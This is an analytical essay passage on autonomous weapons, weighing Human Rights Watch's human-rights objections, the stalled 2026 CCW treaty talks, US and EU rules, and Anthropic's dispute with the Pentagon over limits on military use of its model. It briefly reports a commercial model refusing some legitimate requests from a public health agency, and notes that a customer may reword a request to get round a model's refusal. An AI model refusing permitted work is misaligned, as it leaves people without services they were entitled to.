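The ministry might instead use an autonomous weapon, describing the kind of person it wants dead and leaving the drone to select the victims. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argue that such weapons threaten six human rights obligations and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign against these weapons, so this is an advocate's case. It combines objections to what machines do badly with objections that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

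The argument about the right to life is mostly about what machines do badly. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could read tone of voice and facial expressions well enough to recognise a threat, judge how much force to use or calm somebody down. It argues this partly on the grounds that a machine without emotions can't predict people's emotions. This doesn't follow, since a doctor can predict what a drug will do to a patient without taking it. A better reason is that people may behave strangely when a robot confronts them, and the robot may mistake their fear for aggression.

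Technical objections like these can become outdated quickly. In 2014 Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could program a robot in advance for every situation. Modern systems learn from examples, and the 2025 version says that training couldn't prepare them for everything either, but that is also true of police officers. Human Rights Watch also saw little prospect of a weapon that could defuse a standoff as a human could. But in an experiment published in 2024, conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, by about 20% on average. Those were typed conversations, not hostage negotiations, but it would be unwise to rest a permanent ban on the claim that machines can't persuade anyone.

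Heyns reported the view that robots should be compared with the humans who would otherwise decide, which is "not always a very high standard". He noted that if robots complied with humanitarian law better than soldiers do, as Arkin hopes, states might have a duty to use them. He suspected that compliance would depend on the task. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that has to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal might not.

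Police officers may shoot in self-defence, but the "protect life" principle forbids killing a person to save a piece of equipment. A robot that obeyed human rights law would therefore have to let an attacker destroy it unless a person was in danger. Using robots in police work would remove one of the main reasons police have for shooting people, if governments were willing to lose the robots.

#### Crowds and discrimination

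Judging a crowd is harder than judging one person. Human Rights Watch notes that a peaceful assembly can include pushing and shoving, and that peaceful protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons. Better software might learn to tell such protesters from violent ones. But the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2020 that states must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons to police an assembly, with no exception for accurate ones. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, the committee had said only that states should not develop or use such weapons without first establishing that their use conforms with the law.

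A categorical rule makes sense for assemblies because fear of the weapons can keep people at home even if nobody uses them. Better aim wouldn't solve this problem, since a protester might be more frightened of a machine that never misses.

The argument about discrimination starts from unequal error rates. Human Rights Watch cites 2018 research on three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they exceeded 20% in one program and 34% in the other two. A follow-up in 2019 found that the same companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women to between about 2% and 17%, so public criticism and better data can greatly reduce these errors.

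Some errors are harder to correct. One researcher tested a model on a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, and the model predicted that the wheelchair would go forwards. With more data, it made the same wrong prediction with higher confidence. A weapon can have excellent average accuracy and still be dangerous to people who move in unusual ways, because they are too rare to affect the average much.

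Discrimination can also be the purpose of the system. The ministry wants to find people with Mira's opinions, and if its software finds all of them and nobody else, every killing is discriminatory. Equalising the software's error rates between men and women would not protect her.

#### Privacy

Human Rights Watch argues that developing and using autonomous weapons that rely on AI would probably require mass surveillance, and that such surveillance is neither necessary nor proportionate. Many autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, which searches for radar transmitters, don't need personal data. The argument applies mainly to weapons that search for particular people or kinds of people, and equally to AI targeting systems that leave the firing to humans.

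For those systems, though, the objection gets stronger as the technology improves, because a more accurate list usually requires more data about everybody, including people who will never be on it. Human Rights Watch recognises that collecting more data about a minority could reduce mistakes but would also mean watching that minority more closely.

The rules are also weaker in wartime. Viveros Álvarez observes that European Union law restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, while the Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain no similar restriction because their drafters weren't thinking about data. She argues that human rights law continues to apply alongside the Conventions. If it does, a government can't use a war to justify collecting any data it likes.

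### Is it worse to die by a machine's decision?

The dignity argument is the one most clearly meant to hold for a perfect machine. Human Rights Watch says that its concern would remain even if autonomous weapons made no errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every human being has a worth that anyone who decides to kill must take into account.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is, and what its loss means, can do this.
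3. A machine can't understand these things, and processes people as data.
4. When an autonomous weapon kills, the machine makes the decision.
5. Killing by an autonomous weapon therefore violates human dignity, even if the target is lawful.

Heyns thought that a human should make each decision to kill and bear the moral burden of the death. He pointed out that legal systems around the world are reluctant to try people in their absence, because personal contact matters in grave decisions about another person. Asaro goes further and argues that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill. If that is right, every killing by an autonomous weapon is arbitrary and violates Article 6.

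The main objection is that the victim of a missile aimed by a human fares no better than the victim of an autonomous weapon. A gunner who shells a map reference doesn't consider the worth of each soldier there, and usually doesn't know who they are. If the first premise requires the killer to think about each victim as an individual, it rules out artillery and most bombing, which humanitarian law often permits. If it requires only that a human decides to attack and accepts responsibility for the deaths, the commander who launches an autonomous weapon may satisfy it. In that case the fourth premise is doubtful, because the commander made the decision, but earlier and in more general terms.

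A defender of the argument can reply that timing matters. The gunner's commander has decided to attack these soldiers today, and can call off the attack if they raise a white flag. A commander who sends a weapon to search a city for a week hasn't decided anything about the people it will find. This is a good reply, but it makes dignity a matter of degree, since an autonomous weapon launched at tanks that an officer has just seen is hardly different from a missile.

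The argument also has an awkward consequence if machines would kill fewer people than soldiers would. If an attack by soldiers would kill 20 people and an attack by machines only ten of them, requiring a human to make the decision would mean that the other ten also die. Those ten might not see this as respecting their dignity.

Mira's case shows another limit of the dignity argument. When officials name her and send a drone, several people may have read her file and discussed whether she should die, but killing her is still murder. Human Rights Watch could fairly answer that a human decision is necessary for dignity but not sufficient. Even so, the argument is more useful against a weapon that selects victims from a description than against the targeted killing of someone officials have chosen.

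The third premise rests on the fact that machines are not alive and can't suffer. But even if an AI did one day understand death, few supporters of the argument would be happy to let it kill people. This suggests that they care less about what the killer understands than about whether a human is held accountable for the death.

### Who answers for the death?

The right to a remedy obliges states to investigate unlawful killings, prosecute those responsible and compensate the victims' families. According to the 2014 United Nations report, failing to investigate properly itself violates the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee says that withholding information about a death can violate the relatives' own right not to be ill-treated.

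If the ministry sends an autonomous weapon to kill Mira, the people who sent it are responsible. Human Rights Watch accepts that prosecutors could probably charge people who use or build a weapon clearly intending to kill unlawfully. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the death. For example, an army might send a weapon after enemy fighters, and it might kill a farmer for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

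| Who might answer | The difficulty | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not choose the farmer and may not have foreseen the attack | Launching a weapon one doesn't understand can be reckless |
| Commander | Answers for a subordinate's crime only after failing to prevent or punish it, and can't punish a machine | The weapon is a tool, so the commander answers for where and how the army used it |
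| Programmer | Wrote one part of a system that no single person understands | Can still answer for hiding a known defect |
| Company | American law largely shields military contractors, and a foreign family can rarely afford to sue | Legislatures could make companies pay without proof of fault |
| State | May hide the evidence or refuse to pay | Remains responsible for what its armed forces do |

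The strongest reply is that international law holds a state responsible for its armed forces, so the farmer's family doesn't have to show which officer or line of code was at fault. But state responsibility covers only part of the right to a remedy, which also includes the prosecution of individuals. The European court's ruling on Litvinenko didn't put anybody on trial, and Russia had refused to extradite one of the suspected poisoners, who became a member of parliament.

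Litvinenko's murder also shows that killers can escape punishment even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Governments often protect their own agents. It may make little difference to a bereaved family whether the government is unable to prosecute anyone or refuses to.

Where the law falls short, states could change it. The options Heyns listed include assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, dividing that responsibility among several people, and requiring a review of the recordings after every lethal use. An army could make a named officer sign for each launch and accept liability for what the weapon then does within an agreed area and time.

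It would be unfair to imprison that officer for something nobody could have foreseen. But the officer could refuse to sign for a weapon whose behaviour is too unpredictable, and that refusal would be useful. Personal liability would also restore one of the restraints on governments. Making companies liable instead could have the opposite effect. Human Rights Watch warns that operators might use the weapons more freely if they expected programmers and manufacturers to take the blame.

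### Is existing law enough?

The United States, Russia, Israel and some other states have argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate for autonomous weapons. On this view, the law regulates what an attacker does to people, whatever the technology. It prohibits an army from using a weapon it can't direct at a lawful target, and many states already have a duty to review new weapons before they adopt them. A special ban might also rule out weapons that would have spared civilians.

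Mira's case supports part of this position. Existing law forbids her killing at almost every step, and her government broke clear rules rather than exploiting a loophole. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to the remotely piloted drone that killed her.

The position is less convincing for weapons that select their own targets. Viveros Álvarez doubts that a legal review is enough for software that keeps learning, and wants armies to review AI targeting systems as rigorously as weapons. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, accepts that responsible use of AI could help protect civilians. But he wants the law to state that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force, Ancsy (2026) reports in *Európa Tanács*. Existing treaties don't explicitly require this, so lawyers can still argue over whether Asaro's implicit requirement exists.

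States that call existing law sufficient also usually mean humanitarian law, which doesn't govern police facing a crowd or agents hunting an exile. Human rights law does, but the United States denies that the covenant applies to its forces abroad. A government that takes both positions can call existing law sufficient while rejecting the rules that protect Mira.

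## What limits do treaties, national rules and AI companies set?

Most governments don't think existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. Halfway through a Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference did not agree to negotiate one, because the CCW works by consensus and Russia and the United States resisted.

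### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's 128 member states hold a full review about every five years. At the latest review, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

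The majority then made repeated concessions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it was willing to accept a text that left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly told others that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30 the text contained neither expression, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

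The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. It is a small step, from formulating "elements of an instrument", as the CCW's experts had been doing since 2023, to agreeing to write the instrument itself. Any state can still block the final text or insist that it stay voluntary. A binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

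### The case for a treaty and the case against

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving technology. Supporters of a treaty also have a practical reason to hurry, because armies give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. The CCW banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, when hardly anyone had used them. Autonomous drones are already killing soldiers in Ukraine, so the chance for a similarly early ban on autonomous weapons may be passing.

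Opponents of new rules argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Some also argue that it is too early to write rules while states disagree about what they are regulating. The United States has generally preferred voluntary commitments, including a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI that dozens of states endorsed.

Verification seems a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon overnight, and another can turn it back before an inspection. A state that obeyed a ban might face an enemy that cheated. States have mostly respected the ban on blinding lasers without inspections, but few armies badly wanted those lasers, while many want drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

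A treaty could be useful even without reliable inspections. It would give officers and engineers a clear rule to cite when they refuse an order. Investigators could also examine the wreckage after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and catch some violations, though mostly after people had died.

### Riots are outside the CCW

Even a strict CCW protocol might not protect protesters. Article 1 of the convention, which was amended in 2001 to cover civil wars, excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots" from the convention and its protocols. If the new protocol followed this rule, it could ban a government from using a particular drone against rebels in a civil war but not from using the same drone against a march. Human rights law would still prohibit attacking the march, but the states most likely to order such an attack are the least likely to obey that law.

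States could close this gap by drafting the new instrument to cover policing, because another paragraph of the amended article allows protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 to set a different scope. But they would need the agreement of every government taking part, including some that treat protesters brutally. The November drafts were about specifying and codifying humanitarian law, which suggests that few delegations were trying to write rules for the police.

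Other weapons treaties have dealt with policing in different ways. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines forbids its members to use them "under any circumstances", so their police can't use them either. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow either example. It could also ban the production and sale of these weapons, which would make them harder for police to buy even if the rules on use covered only war.

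A targeted killing in a peaceful country may fall outside the CCW too, because there may be no armed conflict. Some lawyers would disagree, because they think a strike on another state's territory without its consent starts an armed conflict between the two states. Either way, a protocol on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover remotely piloted drones, and it probably wouldn't cover AI targeting systems such as Lavender.

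### A majority vote in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In December 2025, more than 160 states voted for resolution 80/57, which urged the CCW to finish its preparatory work with a view to future negotiations. Russia and the United States were among the few that voted against it.

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 at the same session, which provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The resolution covers military AI in general, so states can discuss software that recommends targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves. The Assembly can also discuss matters outside armed conflict, and its resolutions on military AI affirm that human rights law applies alongside humanitarian law. That makes it a better place than the CCW to deal with repression, though its resolutions aren't binding.

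The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty even when some states block consensus on it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within days. Løvold thinks states serious about rules on AI weapons will now have to leave the CCW.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it. An autonomous weapons treaty without these two countries, and perhaps without China, Israel and India, would leave out most of the main producers. It might still influence the states that stay out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but has hardly used anti-personnel mines itself since 1991. A treaty's influence can fade when governments feel threatened, and five European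 states that border Russia have recently left the landmine treaty.

### A Pentagon rule that the Pentagon can rewrite

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

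The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and its use. This flexibility makes sense for a missile interceptor that has seconds to react, but it makes violations hard to identify. For example, the directive doesn't make clear whether a commander who sends a drone to hunt for targets in a city for a day has used an appropriate level of judgment.

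It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets but doesn't attack them. The policy that people often cite as proof of human control may therefore not apply to the American military's most widely used targeting software.

The directive is internal policy, so a president can have it changed without asking Congress. President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026, according to a letter that Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week later. Gallego's office said the Pentagon had 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego worried that the update would shorten testing and weaken human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a revised directive is in force. Hegseth had already halved the staff of the office that independently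 tests weapons, so testing could weaken even if the wording of the requirement stays the same.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

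The bill's ban on tracking matters most to dissidents, and a later president couldn't remove it by memorandum. But it would bind only the military, and the immigration officials who went after foreign students work for a civilian department. The bill also keeps the word "appropriate" without defining it, so it would make a vague rule harder to change.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, restricts some police uses of AI, such as live facial recognition. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The EU's founding treaties leave national security to its member states, which probably wouldn't have accepted the law without this exemption.

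Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies when police use a surveillance program to investigate ordinary crime, even if an army uses the same program. A government that wants to watch its critics could therefore give the job to an intelligence service and call it national security. Judges might question that label. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments couldn't take their demands for phone companies' data outside EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. But the AI Act's exemption is more explicit than the provision in that case, and people under secret surveillance seldom know they have something to challenge.

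### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the firmest written limits on military AI in 2025 were in a supplier's terms of use, because there was no binding treaty and national rules were flexible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute over these terms. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic allowed its use for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

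| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 27 February | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk and bars military contractors from dealing with it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts, because Hegseth has relied on two different laws |
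| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco strikes down one designation and blocks the wider bans |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to use a weapon lawfully, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. The appeals court majority in Washington found the designation reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

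Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control. It also said that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, a government can lawfully buy or collect scattered records about people, and AI can combine them into a profile of each person in the country. Anthropic said that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

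Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and no one disputed that Anthropic couldn't access the system once the Pentagon had installed it. A few days before calling the company a security risk, Hegseth had threatened to invoke a law that would have treated it as essential to national security, a position that is hard to reconcile with the later one.

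The fear that a model could fail in the middle of an operation has some basis, even if the company has no remote access. Training determines what a model refuses to do, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the American public health agency. Anthropic fixed that problem, and the agency had not been using the government version. A buyer who is still worried can buy something else, and both sides agree that the Pentagon may do so. The attempt to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all is harder to justify.

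Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the Washington case. Constantin reports that she thought Congress had written the law with hostile states and saboteurs in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

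Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Anthropic wins completely, the government will have to stop punishing it, but the Pentagon still won't have to accept the company's two limits.

### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within about a day of Hegseth's deadline. Under the published terms, the military can use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

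On paper, OpenAI secured terms close to what Anthropic had asked for. But OpenAI's limit on weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, the limit may loosen too, even if the contract stays the same. Anthropic's limit didn't depend on government rules in this way.

Google reportedly agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The reported text says that the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no right to veto lawful operations. If the reports are accurate, the limits on surveillance and weapons only state what the parties expect, and Google would have trouble enforcing them.

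Google once went much further. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested its work on Project Maven, it let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped those promises in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. This argument is reasonable if the alternative is a Chinese lead, but it leaves open what Google would refuse to do for a democratic government that abuses its power.

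In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by the Israeli military's Unit 8200. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's investigation found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. The company continued to supply other parts of the Israeli military.

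This is probably the clearest case of a large technology company cutting off a military surveillance programme, but Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed it. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data because it respects its customers' privacy. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved the recordings elsewhere and was apparently planning to use Amazon's cloud.

### Can a refusal stop a government?

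A supplier can enforce its limits only if it knows what the customer is doing. Anthropic could see governments misusing its public service and ban their accounts. But on the Pentagon's classified systems, it couldn't see directly how the military used Claude, and its restrictions were contractual terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. If an official had broken them, Anthropic would have depended on a leak to find out.

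A company could instead train a model to refuse, which would work even if no one monitored how the customer used it. But the customer may reword the request, or decide that the model is too unreliable to buy. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. An American company now has to refuse before the military starts to rely on its product, when the company knows least about how the military will use it.

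The government can also go to another supplier. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. When Google left Maven in 2018, other contractors continued the project, and it grew into the system that American forces used to find targets in Iran. Similarly, Chinese exporters sold armed drones to governments that the United States had turned down.

A company's refusal blocks a system only if every other company capable of supplying it also refuses. If four companies could supply a system and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 24%. Companies don't decide independently, so the real chance could be higher or lower. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and an industry-wide standard would be much harder to get around. But a rival may see a refusal as a chance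 to win a contract, and every company has now seen that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so nobody can refuse to supply it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models but are good enough for much surveillance work. Mali's government reportedly turned to locally run models. In his June memorandum, Trump also told the Pentagon to adapt open-source AI for military use. An autonomous drone may not need a leading model. The one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia steered itself with a commercially available chip.

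Refusals therefore mostly delay a government and draw attention to what it wants to do. The Pentagon needed at least half a year to replace most of Anthropic's software, and required the company to keep supplying it in the meantime. Claude was still used in the war on Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline. Anthropic's limits wouldn't have prevented that, since they didn't prohibit targeting work in which a human approves the strikes. They also protected only Americans from mass surveillance, so they wouldn't have helped a dissident in another country.

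The publicity may have been more valuable. Before February, few people knew that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of commercial AI. By June a Senate committee had approved limits on some of the same uses, though many senators had their own reasons to want the limits.

### Should companies have this power?

The usual objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. After Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product, the military can't be sure the product will work when needed. The worry is realistic, since in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on his company's satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk, a private businessman, made that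 decision during a war between two other countries, whose voters could not remove him.

Declining to sell something is different from controlling how the buyer uses it. A company that won't help build a surveillance system is much like a soldier who won't fire on a crowd, except that the soldier risks prison and the company usually risks losing a contract. The company's refusal takes no power away from the government, which can look for another supplier. But a company that can switch off a weapon during a battle does have power over the government. Anthropic's restrictions were closer to a refusal to sell, because it announced them in advance and had no way to switch Claude off.

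Most Americans seem comfortable with AI companies limiting how the government uses their products. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline, found that 67% thought technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. When the question set out the trade-off, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% said they should have to give the military full access. Support for allowing such restrictions was lower among Republicans (43%) than Democrats (58%).

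These opinions may not be firm. More than half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and opposition to autonomous weapons tends to soften when people hear about their advantages. Many people apparently want somebody to be able to say no to the government, but they don't much trust the companies that currently do so. Asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% chose AI companies and another 14% the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

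Legislation would be a better basis for the two limits. It would apply to every supplier and to open-weight models, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. Companies would also not have to choose between their principles and their largest customer. This solution isn't available under a dictatorship, where a local company that refuses to help the secret police may face worse than losing a contract. Foreign suppliers can refuse more safely, so they may be the only ones that do, but their refusal only limits the government until it finds another supplier or downloads what it needs.
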